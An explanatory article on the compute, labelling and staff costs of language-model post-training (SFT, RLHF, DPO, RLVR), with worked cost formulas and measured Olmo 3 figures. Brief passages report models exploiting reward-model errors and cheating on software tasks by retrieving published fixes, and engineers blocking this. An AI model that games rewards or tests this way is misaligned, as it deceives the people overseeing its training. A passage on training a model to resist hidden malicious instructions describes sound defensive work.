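# Where the money goes in post-training and what that means for safety work

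## What post-training consists of and what has to be paid for

Post-training is all the training a language model goes through after it has learned to predict text. The earlier phase, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models continued the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 base model gave the right name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a post-trained version of the same model, gave the name and the dates of the president's two terms, then stopped. Post-training also teaches models to reason at length, use tools and refuse some requests.

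In post-training, developers pay to sample outputs from models, label them, compute the model's updates, and run experiments before the final run. These costs matter for AI safety because much safety work either consists of post-training or studies its results. They affect which researchers can take part and whether developers keep paying for human judgement when a model can supply a cheaper substitute.

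### One prompt through the pipeline

If a prompt asks for an explanation of compound interest in fewer than 100 words, and for the value of £1,000 after three years at 5%, a program can check the word count and the value (£1,157.63). Deciding whether the explanation is clear and suits the person who asked takes judgement.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer obtains a good answer to a prompt, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each token of that answer more probable. In the recipe that OpenAI's InstructGPT established in 2022, people wrote most of these answers, about 10,000 of them, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Today other models write most of them. For the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA took mathematics answers from Kimi K3, proofs from DeepSeek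 V4 Pro and competitive-programming answers from GLM-5.2, all models from Chinese developers. Some developers avoid other companies' models altogether. Microsoft AI, for example, trained *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) on answers from the model's own specialised versions. SFT can also involve labelling. For the chat data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), an earlier and larger NVIDIA model, engineers sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one that a scoring model ranked highest. Developers therefore pay for sampling and labelling in SFT as well as for gradient updates.

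Preference training deals with the part of the answer that no program can check. As Lambert explains, developers cannot write down what people want as a precise formula, so they use comparisons as a proxy. The model writes two answers to the compound-interest prompt, and a person or an LLM judge (a language model with instructions to score or compare) says which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then fit a reward model to many such pairs. The reward model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* a score *r(x, y)*, and its training makes the following probability agree with the labels:

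P(A beats B) = σ(*r(x, A)* − *r(x, B)*)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so a large lead in score means near-certainty that A wins. Next, the main model samples fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and gradient updates change the main model to increase

average of *r(x, y)* − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model).

The KL term measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the model tends to drift towards answers that exploit errors in the reward model.

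Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]),

where A is the preferred answer, π is the probability under the current model and π₀ the probability under the starting model. In effect, the update makes A more likely relative to B than it was at the start. Lambert calls DPO far cheaper to run and estimates that it delivers about 80% or more of the final performance. Even so, leading developers have largely dropped it. Finbarr Timbers, a former engineer at the Allen Institute for AI, makes this observation in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* and notes that the institute's open Olmo 3 models are an exception.

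Either people or models can label the pairs, and many developers use both. Microsoft AI trained its reward model only on the preferences of human annotators from several vendors. It then added LLM judges, which the team can redirect without waiting for new human data and a retrained reward model. Labeling with models also takes computation. Microsoft AI's reward model gives noisier scores to answers that come later in a group, so the company runs it once for each answer, putting a different answer first each time. NVIDIA uses a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. The company trained a new version that reasons more briefly and also adopted a faster generation method, and together these changes sped up RLHF substantially.

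In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's answers. The model might write 16 answers to the compound-interest prompt. The program counts the words in each answer and compares its sum with £1,157.63. The update then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. NVIDIA samples 16 answers, or rollouts, per prompt, and each may run to 128,000 tokens late in training. Many rollouts teach the model little, because if all 16 answers pass or all fail, the comparison within the group gives no direction for an update. Microsoft AI therefore samples 16 answers first and samples another 128 only if the share of correct ones falls within a set range.

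For a question with a known answer, the program can be a few lines long. A task that takes the model many steps needs an RL environment, which combines the task with tools, a starting state and a scoring rule. For its financial tasks, NVIDIA built an environment in which the model searches company filings, extracts evidence and submits an answer with its sources.

The boundaries between stages have become less clear. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA ran RLVR, then software-engineering tasks, then RLHF, and kept the software tasks separate because their rollouts are much slower to generate. Half a year later, it ran RLVR and RLHF together and sent each sample to whichever program or reward model suited it. It then added a stage that used separate specialist models, or teachers, which it had trained for areas such as agent tasks, reasoning and conversation. The final model wrote its own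 answer to each prompt, and the relevant teacher supplied the probability it would have given to each token of that answer. These probabilities act as labels for every token. Computing them takes only one pass through the teacher per answer, though someone must first pay to train the teacher.

### The cost lines

| Cost line | What the developer pays for | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Generating outputs, from the model in training or from a model it will imitate | GPU-hours, or price per token |
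| Labelling | Annotators' time; runs of a reward model, LLM judge or checking program | Price per label, or GPU-hours |
| Gradient updates | The computation that changes the weights | GPU-hours |
| Development compute | Trials, failed runs and comparisons outside the final run | GPU-hours |
| Staff | People who design, run and check all of this | Salaries |
| RL environments | Tasks, tools, isolated machines and scoring programs | Contracts with vendors, engineers' time |

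A GPU-hour is one graphics processor occupied for one hour. Sampling tends to be slow because a model must finish each token before it can start the next. Producing a verdict with an LLM judge is technically sampling, but it counts as labelling here because its purpose is to label.

Public breakdowns often leave out staff and RL environments, which can be a serious omission. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA worked with data vendors on questions that take 50 to 100 searches to answer. To stop the model from cheating on software tasks by looking up the published fix, its engineers deleted every later change from each copy of the code. They also blocked the commands that could have downloaded the fix again. A count of GPU-hours includes none of this work. Staff numbers also limit which methods a developer can attempt. In the Interconnects conversation, Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 with Timbers,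 recalls that its post-training strained Ai2's organisational capacity, and he says this is partly why the recipe was simple.

### What a price includes

A marginal cost is the price of one more unit when everything else is already in place. For Microsoft AI, one more score from the reward model takes a short computation. The full cost includes the human preferences behind that reward model, the staff who filtered them for bias, and new data whenever the model in training learns to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Comparing the marginal cost of an AI label with the full cost of a human one, including recruitment and training, exaggerates the gap. The AI label may also depend on human labels that somebody bought earlier.

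The final run produces the released model, and development covers everything its designers tried on the way. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that development took most of the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3. A group that repeats a published recipe may pay for little more than the final run, but inventing a recipe means paying for development as well.

Activities can also rank differently depending on whether they are measured in money, GPU-hours or energy. During RLVR for one of the Olmo 3 models, sampling and computing updates took the same number of GPU-hours, but Morrison and colleagues estimate that sampling used nearly five times as much energy. The GPUs computing updates were idle much of the time, and a rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle. Human labels cost money but use almost no GPU-hours or energy, so accounting in either of those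 units understates the cost of a project that relies heavily on human judgement.

### Which of this is safety work

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) divides the field into three parts: SFT teaches form, preference training teaches taste using a learned judge, and RLVR teaches judgement using a program. This division describes how the scoring works. Developers use every kind of scoring both for alignment, meaning work to make a model behave as people intend, and for skill, so preference training can't simply be counted as alignment and RLVR as skill.

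*Nemotron 3 Ultra* includes safety training at several stages. Its SFT data include about 135,000 safety examples, with answers that models wrote under a written policy. Its main RLVR stage mixes safety with code, mathematics and office work. One of its specialist teachers learned to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents. A program scored it by checking whether it had carried out the attacker's command, so no human had to label individual answers. Preference training improves skill as well as behavior. In the Interconnects conversation, Lambert remarks that models get better at mathematics and code from it.

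Microsoft AI comes closer than most developers to accounting for safety separately, because it trained one specialist model for "helpfulness and safety" alongside two for technical work. In that specialist's safety training, an answer that breaks policy receives the minimum reward, however good it is otherwise. The team had found that the reward model, built from general human preferences, still gave 87.8% of such answers at least 3 out of 5, which made it a poor guide to policy. But the same specialist also learned style, factual accuracy and instruction-following. When the company merged the three specialists, helpfulness and safety made up 33% of the examples in the SFT mixture but only 2% of the tokens, because technical answers are far longer. Neither number is safety's true share of the budget. Any claim that a developer spends a given percentage of its post-training on alignment depends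 on choices such as what counts as alignment and whether to measure it in examples or tokens.

The phrase "safety work" also has three meanings that are easy to confuse. One is training a product to behave. Anthropic says in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that post-training aimed to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in its constitution, a document that describes how the model should act. Companies have commercial reasons to pay for this because customers want reliable products.

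Safety work can also mean alignment research, such as research into why training produces bad behaviour, whether a remedy works and how to tell. This produces knowledge that outsiders can also use. It may require a full post-training pipeline, or only a small model and a few well-chosen comparisons.

The remaining meaning is human oversight of training, in which people examine what a model does, what its data contain and what its scoring rules reward. This oversight can be thorough or very thin. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* translated its safety examples into six languages, used an automatic similarity check to remove 10–15% of them per language, and had people spot-check the highest- and lowest-scoring translations. Anthropic employs crowd workers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack its models, and their work serves both the product and its oversight. The amount of human labeling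 is therefore not the same as the amount of careful human oversight. A worker who quickly picks the more pleasant of two answers supplies a label, but may have neither the time nor the expertise to notice a subtle fault in both. A developer could replace many such labels with AI labels and lose little oversight, or keep buying them while slow, expert oversight disappeared.

We need the cost evidence to answer two questions. The first is who can afford alignment research at these prices. Lambert reports that a single reinforcement-learning run for Olmo 3.1, a mid-sized model, occupied 224 GPUs for about 28 days, whereas Verma filled a long book with experiments that each used one or a few GPUs. Only some research questions can be studied on the smaller budget. The second is whether cheap AI labels are displacing careful human judgement or freeing people to spend their time on the cases where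 it matters most.

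## Why sampling can cost more than learning: the arithmetic

When a language model processes one token, it uses each of its weights in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A model with N weights, or parameters, therefore needs about 2N operations per token, the estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). This calculation is called the forward pass, and sampling runs one forward pass after another. A gradient update also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. *CWM* (2025), a report on Meta's research model for code, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because it computes gradients for both the weights and their inputs. An update therefore takes about 6N operations per token.

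Updates therefore take three times as many operations as sampling. The gap widens if training includes a KL penalty, because the starting model must also process every token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) includes this extra step in its count for reinforcement learning, which comes to 10N operations per token, a fifth of them for sampling. But developers pay for GPU time, and some operations can take a GPU much longer than others.

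### Why sampling uses GPUs poorly

A GPU generates the tokens of an answer one at a time, and for each token it has to read the model's weights from memory. An 8-billion-parameter model with two bytes per weight takes up 16 billion bytes. NVIDIA's H800 GPU reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second and performs up to 989.5 trillion operations per second (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *RollArt*). It therefore needs about 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights once, but only about 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. When it generates a single answer, the GPU spends more than 99% of its time waiting for memory.

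Generating many answers together helps because the GPU can read the weights once per step for all of them. By the same figures, an H800 would need to generate about 300 answers at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. But each answer needs a cache of intermediate results for all its earlier tokens. These caches limit how many answers fit in memory, and the GPU has to read the caches at every step.

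*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) relates the two limits through an identity:

utilisation of arithmetic ÷ utilisation of memory bandwidth = operations per byte in the job ÷ operations per byte at which the GPU is balanced.

In its example, a model generating 64 answers at once performed about 11 operations per byte on an H20 GPU, whose balance point is 74. Even when the job used 80% of the memory bandwidth, it used only 12% of the arithmetic capacity. The H800's balance point is about 295 at 16-bit precision, so a job with 11 operations per byte would use about 3% of its arithmetic capacity at the same share of bandwidth.

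An update avoids this problem because the answer already exists, so the GPU can process thousands of its tokens in parallel each time it reads a weight. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference in terms of depth, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. Sampling an answer of T tokens requires T forward passes in sequence, whereas an update has no such chain.

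Estimates of actual utilisation vary widely. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% for pretraining and SFT. For reinforcement learning as a whole, they give 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining.

### A worked ratio

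Suppose, purely for illustration, that sampling runs at 3% utilisation and updates at 30%. Dividing operations by utilisation gives the GPU time per token, in units of the time the GPU would need at full speed:

- sampling: 2N ÷ 0.03 ≈ 67N
- update: 6N ÷ 0.30 = 20N

Sampling now costs 3.3 times as much as the update. If the developer discards half the rollouts as uninformative, each useful token requires two sampled tokens, and the ratio rises to 6.7.

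N cancels out of the ratio, so sampling costs more per token whenever updates achieve more than three times the utilisation of sampling. The 30% figure is high for reinforcement learning. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports 10.5% utilisation on the GPUs that computed updates in one run. With that figure and 3% for sampling, the ratio falls to about 1.2 to 1 before counting any discards. Sampling therefore often costs more than learning, but this depends on the workload and the system.

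*FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) directly compares sampling and training speeds for a Qwen model trained on software tasks at the cloud company Snowflake. Each sampling GPU produced about 710 tokens per second in a live run. Each training GPU processed 4,438 tokens per second, about six times as many, when the researchers replayed recorded rollouts. The comparison somewhat favors training, because the replay involved no waiting and its tokens included prompts and tool outputs that the model had not written. In the live run, about a third of the rollout slots were waiting for commands to finish between turns.

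### Stragglers, idle trainers and discarded rollouts

In synchronous training, the update can't start until the slowest rollout in the batch finishes, and some rollouts take far longer than others. In *TIDE*, Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) used eight GPUs to train a model to write database queries. Within 36 seconds, 99% of the rollouts had finished, but the slowest took 157 seconds. GPUs that had finished sat idle, and the others worked on batches too small to use them well. Across two tasks and several types of GPU, these two losses consumed 17–40% of the GPU-hours in each step. The problem can be even worse with large reasoning models. In tests with DeepSeek-R1 on 16 GPUs, *BatchGen* (2026) attributes 30–80% of rollout time to the last few sequences.

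Continuous batching starts a new rollout whenever one ends, which reduces the compute wasted waiting for a batch's longest rollouts to finish. In *Olmo 3* (2025), rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens and could reach about 32,000. Ai2's engineers calculated that waiting for every rollout in a fixed batch would have wasted up to 54% of the sampling compute.

Asynchronous training goes further by letting sampling continue during updates. The system behind *INTELLECT-3* (2025), an open model from Prime Intellect, keeps a constant number of rollouts in progress and loads new weights while they are running, so one rollout may contain text from several versions of the model. Training on text from outdated versions can make learning unstable, so the system discards rollouts that span too many versions. Jacob and colleagues keep every rollout current by changing the weights only after the last rollout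 has arrived. In the meantime, idle GPUs start computing gradients from finished rollouts. This made training up to 1.36 times as fast as their synchronous baseline.

Even in asynchronous training, the GPUs that compute updates sit idle if sampling can't keep up. In two runs on coding tasks, Chen and colleagues found that these GPUs waited 30% and 74% of the time. This idle time lowers the effective utilisation of updates, and accounts that divide GPU-hours by machine count it as an update cost even though slow sampling caused it. They can therefore understate the cost of sampling.

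Those two runs also discarded rollouts for different reasons. In the first, the system dropped 60% of the rollouts it launched, mainly because enough others had finished. Stopping a rollout early saves part of its cost, so dropping 60% does not necessarily multiply the sampling bill by 2.5. In the second, the model solved 55% of problems on every attempt. The rollouts on those problems ran to completion and cost the full amount, but provided no learning signal.

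### Rollout length, group size and model size

Longer rollouts increase the operations for sampling and updates in the same proportion, so the three-to-one ratio between them stays the same. Part of the increase comes from attention, the mechanism through which each token draws on earlier ones. By the formula in *CWM*, attention at 32,768 tokens adds about 60% to the operations of an 8-billion-parameter model with 36 layers and an internal width of 4,096. However, utilisation during sampling falls, because long answers need larger caches and leave more stragglers. In *Jet-RL*, Xi, Ruan and colleagues (2026) varied the maximum length from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, and found that sampling took more than 70% of training time beyond 8,000 tokens.

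Group size affects how many rollouts the developer wastes. If the model passes a task with probability q, and attempts are independent, then the chance that a group of G rollouts contains both passes and failures is

1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G.

At a 90% pass rate, 57% of groups of eight rollouts are useful, compared with 81% of groups of 16. Doubling the group size therefore cuts the sampling cost per useful rollout by about 30%, although the developer pays for twice as many rollouts per prompt. At a 50% pass rate, more than 99% of groups of eight are already useful, so larger groups barely reduce this cost. Chen and colleagues give 8 or 16 as the usual group size, and 64 for the difficult task of writing low-level GPU code.

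The same money could also buy more prompts. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) treats the sampling budget as the product of prompts per step, rollouts per prompt and number of updates, so increasing one within a fixed budget means reducing at least one of the others. When all rollouts cost the same, the theoretical analysis in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) favours more prompts over more rollouts per prompt. Long prompts weaken that conclusion, because the model can process a prompt once and reuse the result for all its rollouts.

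A larger model raises the cost of both sampling and learning without directly changing their ratio. It affects the ratio indirectly by leaving less memory for caches, so fewer answers can be generated at once. Mixture-of-experts models complicate the arithmetic because they use only some of their weights for each token. The Qwen model that Yao and He trained has 125 billion parameters in its main body but uses 6 billion per token. The number of operations per token depends on the 6 billion, but different tokens use different weights, so the GPU may have to read many more for a batch.

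### The cost of a useful example

These quantities fit into one formula. For a single output,

cost per useful training example = (S + L) ÷ a + U,

where S is the cost of sampling the output, L the cost of labelling it, a the share of labelled outputs that training uses, and U the cost of the gradient update. With T tokens in the output, a GPU price of p per second and a peak speed of F operations per second,

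S = p × 2NT ÷ (sampling utilisation × F)

U = p × 6NT ÷ (update utilisation × F).

L depends on who or what does the scoring. A checking program uses almost no GPU time, but running tests or starting software environments can delay training. A reward model needs one forward pass over the finished answer, and the GPU can process the answer's tokens in parallel. If the reward model is as large as the main model and runs at 30% utilisation, it costs about 7N per token, a tenth of the sampling cost.

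An LLM judge that reasons before answering uses ten times as much GPU time for each token it writes as for each token it reads. For a judge with J parameters that reads T tokens and writes R tokens, the GPU time is 2JT ÷ 0.30 + 2JR ÷ 0.03. The length of its reasoning matters most when the answers are short. If a judge as large as the main model writes 1,000 tokens about a 200-token answer, scoring the answer takes more than five times as much GPU time as sampling it.

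The table applies the formula to an 8-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000-token answers on H800 GPUs. It uses the utilisation figures above, a discard rate of one half, and a price of $2 per GPU-hour, which is within the $1.50–3.00 range that Denain and Wu use. The judges write 5,000 tokens per answer, and the person spends two minutes at $30 an hour. All these values are illustrative.

| Scorer | Sampling (cents) | Scoring (cents) | Update (cents) | Largest cost |
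|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.60 | about 0 | 0.09 | Sampling, 87% |
| Reward model, same size | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Sampling, 80% |
| Reasoning judge, same size | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.09 | Sampling, 57% |
| Reasoning judge, five times larger | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.09 | Judging, 72% |
| Paid person | 0.60 | 200 | 0.09 | Labelling, over 99% |

Even if a person earned a tenth as much or worked ten times as fast, labelling would still be the largest cost. Fitting a reward model to human preferences is therefore appealing, because it spreads the cost of each human label over many automatic scores. If a developer buys 100,000 labels at $1 each and then scores 10 million rollouts, the labels add one cent per score. That is still more than the cost of sampling in this example, so human labels can remain a large expense even when a machine does all the scoring during training.

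Scoring also costs more when GPUs are reserved for it but sit mostly idle. Gao and colleagues reserved four GPUs for a reward model in a run on software tasks and found average utilisation of 7.4%. Moving the scoring to a shared service that charges by usage raised utilisation to 88%.

### SFT and DPO: sample once, train many times

Reinforcement learning needs fresh rollouts because the model keeps changing. SFT and DPO train on a fixed set of answers, so the developer can spread the cost of those answers, (S + L) ÷ a, over every pass and training run that uses them. If the developer buys the answers, their price replaces S. With a free public dataset, the formula reduces to U, the cost of the update.

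SFT takes 6N operations per token on each pass. DPO takes 8N because the starting model also has to process both answers in the pair, which is why Besta and colleagues describe it as "SFT-like, but not free." A developer who stores the starting model's probabilities only has to compute them once, so later passes take 6N.

At the illustrative utilisation rates, sampling a preference pair has a one-time cost of 67N per token, and each pass of DPO costs 27N, so by the third pass the updates have cost more than the sampling. A researcher who tries ten settings on the same pairs pays for sampling and labels only once, whereas ten reinforcement-learning runs would each need their own rollouts. This makes DPO and SFT much cheaper for controlled comparisons, even if a single run looks only modestly cheaper. But a model trained on fixed pairs can't try new behaviour and receive a label for it.

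Labels can still be the largest cost. If a person takes two minutes to compare a pair, that comparison costs far more than ten training passes over the pair. A pair labelled by an LLM judge costs about as much as the table indicates, and the developer can often run the judge at higher utilisation because no training run is waiting for it.

### When updates are the constraint

Learning can cost more than sampling when the model is small, the answers are short and there are few GPUs. Sampling needs memory for the caches and one copy of the weights. An update typically also stores gradients, the optimizer's running averages and intermediate results for the backward pass. Yao and He count 16 bytes per parameter for one common optimizer, excluding the intermediate results. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model would need 128 billion bytes, more than an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold. During sampling,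 the weights alone would take 16 billion bytes.

*Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference with a 3-billion-parameter model solving school mathematics problems on eight GPUs. Raising the number of simultaneous rollouts from 8 to 512 made sampling 21 times faster per token. Updates ran out of memory beyond 32 rollouts per GPU, so the researchers had to process larger batches in sequential pieces.

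PODS (Policy Optimization with Down-Sampling) samples many rollouts and trains on a few. From n rollouts, it selects the m whose rewards have the greatest variance. When the reward is pass or fail, this means taking half from the highest-scoring rollouts and half from the lowest, which gives the update a clear contrast. In six set-ups with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, on either one GPU or eight, PODS reached the standard method's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster.

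Under this cost model, training on only some of the rollouts saves more when updates make up a larger share of the total cost. Suppose sampling runs at 15% utilisation and updates at 10%, so that a sampled token costs 13N and an update token 60N. Training on 16 of 64 rollouts then costs 61% less than training on all 64. Under the earlier assumptions of 3% and 30%, the saving is only 17%, because sampling accounts for most of the cost. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer using PODS pays to generate all the rollouts before choosing which to discard.

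The experiments also show limits to sampling more. In the set-up Xu and colleagues studied most closely, accuracy peaked at about 64 rollouts per prompt and declined beyond 128, as memory filled up and the extra answers added little variety. They recommend training on a quarter to a half of the rollouts. They tested only tasks with verifiable answers, and note that using more prompts with fewer rollouts each might produce similar gains.

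Large systems can run into the same constraint. *RL in the Wild* (2025) reports a mathematics task whose update phase took 301 seconds on 32 GPUs and 449 seconds on 128, because communication between the GPUs became the limiting factor. The larger set-up used about six times as many GPU-hours for that phase. In *CaPtain* (2026), a project that trained models to control robots, engineers shortened each training round by 31%, mostly by speeding up sampling and simulation, and updates then became the bottleneck. The bottleneck can therefore shift between sampling and updates during a project as engineers speed up one of them.

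### Prices, engineering and failed attempts

The formula takes the price of a GPU-hour as given, but that price depends on the GPU. By Gao and colleagues' figures, an H20 costs about a third as much as an H800. It has only 15% of the arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth, which suits sampling. On a mathematics task with long answers, six H20s completed the rollouts in 49–79% of the time two H800s took, at similar cost. The H800s were faster on a game with many short turns, where the model mostly reads. A developer who matches hardware to the task may therefore pay less for sampling than the number of GPU-hours suggests.

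Engineering quality can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Yao and He started with open-source software that trained their model at about 395 tokens per second per GPU. Rewriting much of it raised the speed to 4,438 on the same eight GPUs. This elevenfold improvement is larger than the ratio between sampling and updates in the worked example, and it could not have been predicted from N or T. A small research group that uses standard software may face very different costs from a company that trains the same model with a team of systems engineers.

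The cost of one useful example also doesn't tell us how many examples a project needs. Gholipour and colleagues prefer to measure the total cost of reaching a chosen level of quality, since the model may learn less from a cheaper rollout. Only 12 of the 80 methods they compared had reported reductions in both the cost of running rollouts and the amount of sampling needed for learning.

Failures add to the total cost at every scale. In Gao and colleagues' software-task experiment, a training step averaged 366 seconds when all went well and 513 seconds when environments failed to start properly. In their production system, such failures occurred about once every ten steps. Whole runs can fail too, and developers repeat successful ones with different settings before choosing a recipe. They can't predict from the cost per example how many attempts that will take.

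## What measured training runs show

The balance between sampling and learning depends on utilisation, which developers can only estimate until someone measures a run. Morrison and colleagues measured runs for Olmo 3, Ai2's family of open models. The models come in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each with an Instruct version that answers directly and a Think version that writes out long reasoning first.

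### Hours and energy by stage

Ai2 trained the models on H100 GPUs in Texas, and the researchers recorded each GPU's power draw several times a second. They estimated the whole data centre's energy use by multiplying the GPU figure by 1.74 to account for the rest of the servers, then by 1.2 for cooling and other overheads. The GPU-hour counts don't rely on this estimate. During reinforcement learning, one group of GPUs sampled rollouts while another computed updates, and the counts include every GPU in both groups for the whole run, even when it was idle.

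The table shows the post-training that each version received separately. The last two rows are worked out from the stage figures in the study's appendix.

| | 32B Think | 32B Instruct | 7B Think | 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, GPU-hours | – | 647 | – | 167 |
| DPO, GPU-hours | 661 | 775 | 286 | 225 |
| RLVR updates, GPU-hours | 27,400 | 2,853 | 4,880 | 472 |
| RLVR sampling, GPU-hours | 68,500 | 2,853 | 4,880 | 3,305 |
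| Total GPU-hours | 96,561 | 7,128 | 10,046 | 4,169 |
| Total energy, kWh | 98,464 | 5,659 | 8,524 | 4,646 |
| Sampling's share of GPU-hours | 71% | 40% | 49% | 79% |
| Sampling's share of energy | 87% | 63% | 72% | 89% |

The 32B Think model took 13.5 times as many GPU-hours as the 32B Instruct model and 17 times as much energy. Nearly all the difference comes from reinforcement learning. The GPUs computing updates processed 18.7 billion tokens for Think and 564 million for Instruct, because Think generated longer rollouts and trained for more steps.

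At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, reinforcement learning for 32B Think cost about $192,000 and DPO about $1,300. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) uses the same price and describes it as close to that year's median on-demand price for the project's GPU. The more expensive stage improved performance at both model sizes, with RLVR scoring 8–13 points higher than DPO on instruction-following tests and 5–6 points higher on complex reasoning.

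The 17-fold gap leaves out an earlier stage that both versions share, in which Ai2 trained the 32B model on examples of long reasoning. Ai2 ran this stage twice with different settings and merged the results, which took 18,070 GPU-hours in all. Instruct received this training because it improved performance in mathematics and code. A developer who wanted only one of the two models would still have to run the shared stage. With that stage included, Think took about 4.5 times the GPU-hours of Instruct and 4 times the energy.

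### What the 87% measures

Sampling used 87% of the energy and 71% of the GPU-hours in the 32B Think model's own post-training. GPU rent depends on hours, so 71% is closer to sampling's share of the cost. At $2 per GPU-hour, the GPUs used for sampling cost $137,000 and those used for updating the model cost $55,000.

The two shares differ because the update GPUs spent about 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. Sampling GPUs drew about 600 watts each, but update GPUs averaged between 130 and 220 watts, depending on the run. Roughly $41,000 of the $55,000 therefore paid for idle hardware. Counting those idle hours as part of sampling, because slow sampling caused them, raises sampling's share of the GPU-hours to 92%. If rollouts had arrived instantly, the developer would have needed only about 8% of the GPU-hours.

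Sampling's share of the energy is also less certain than it looks. For all four models, the energy listed for sampling equals the GPU-hours multiplied by 600 watts and the overhead factors, which suggests that the researchers used one typical power value. The overhead factor of 1.74 multiplies GPU power, so it assigns little server power to an idle GPU, even though the server's fans, memory and processors keep running. If the servers used for updates drew as much non-GPU power as those used for sampling, sampling's share would fall to about 79%.

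The GPU-hour split has a different weakness, because it partly reflects how engineers divided the cluster. They assigned 2.5 sampling GPUs to each update GPU for 32B Think and seven for 7B Instruct, but only one for the other two models. The update GPUs in the 32B Instruct run drew only about 130 watts, the lowest of the four runs, so they were probably idle even more than in the others. The 40% in the table therefore understates sampling's share of that run's cost.

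Moving GPUs from updates to sampling would reduce the waste, but only to a degree. Yao and He count 16 bytes of memory per parameter for a common optimizer, so updating a 32-billion-parameter model takes at least seven 80-gigabyte GPUs. Morrison and colleagues add that extra sampling GPUs don't fully solve the problem, because the update may still have to wait for a few very long rollouts.

The token count also provides a check on the earlier arithmetic. Updating a 32-billion-parameter model on 18.7 billion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²¹ operations at 6N per token, or roughly 4% of what the update GPUs could have done at full speed. Sampling the same tokens takes 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, about 0.5% of the sampling GPUs' capacity. These estimates leave out attention and any rollouts that never reached training, so true utilisation was somewhat higher. Even so, they are far below the 30% and 3%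 in the worked example. Because both fall short by a similar factor, the ratio of sampling cost to update cost is still similar to the example's, at 2.5 against 3.3. But a budget that used the example's utilisation rates and assumed half the rollouts were discarded would have covered only about a quarter of this run's cost.

### Trials, failed runs and generated data

The figures so far cover only the final runs. Development took 82.2% of all the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3.

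| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share | Total at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 68.5% | $8.1 million |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 97.5% | $5.0 million |
| SFT | 299,635 | 21,293 | 92.9% | $0.6 million |
| DPO | 67,269 | 1,947 | 97.1% | $0.1 million |
| RL updates | 503,049 | 35,605 | 92.9% | $1.0 million |
| RL sampling | 909,581 | 79,537 | 91.3% | $1.8 million |
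| Total | 8,335,040 | 1,485,329 | 82.2% | $16.7 million |

Reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or $2.8 million, of which the four final runs accounted for only $230,000. Ai2 used 11 GPU-hours in development for each GPU-hour in a final run. Over the whole project, sampling used 64% of the reinforcement-learning hours, a somewhat smaller share than in the final 32B Think run.

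Development accounts for more than 91% of compute in every post-training stage. The share is lowest for pretraining, where the final run is large compared with the experiments before it. A final DPO run, by contrast, takes so little compute that developers can train many candidates, and Ai2 used about 35 times as much compute on the whole stage as on the final runs alone. Several of the same researchers had earlier studied models whose development centred on pretraining, and put development at about half of all compute. They attribute the increase to the number of stages, since each has its own settings and data choices to test. Denain and Wu found a comparable pattern in company-wide spending.

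Ai2's experiments determined which data, rewards and settings went into the final recipe, so a high development share doesn't mean that it wasted most of its compute. For a group that wants to discover something new about training, the full $2.8 million is a better guide to cost than the $230,000.

Ai2 used a further 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer with AMD processors, to generate training data for SFT and DPO. It also used this time to identify prompts that the model already solved too often to learn from, so that it could remove them before reinforcement learning. Much of this compute therefore also went to sampling, but neither the 87% nor the 1.4 million includes it.

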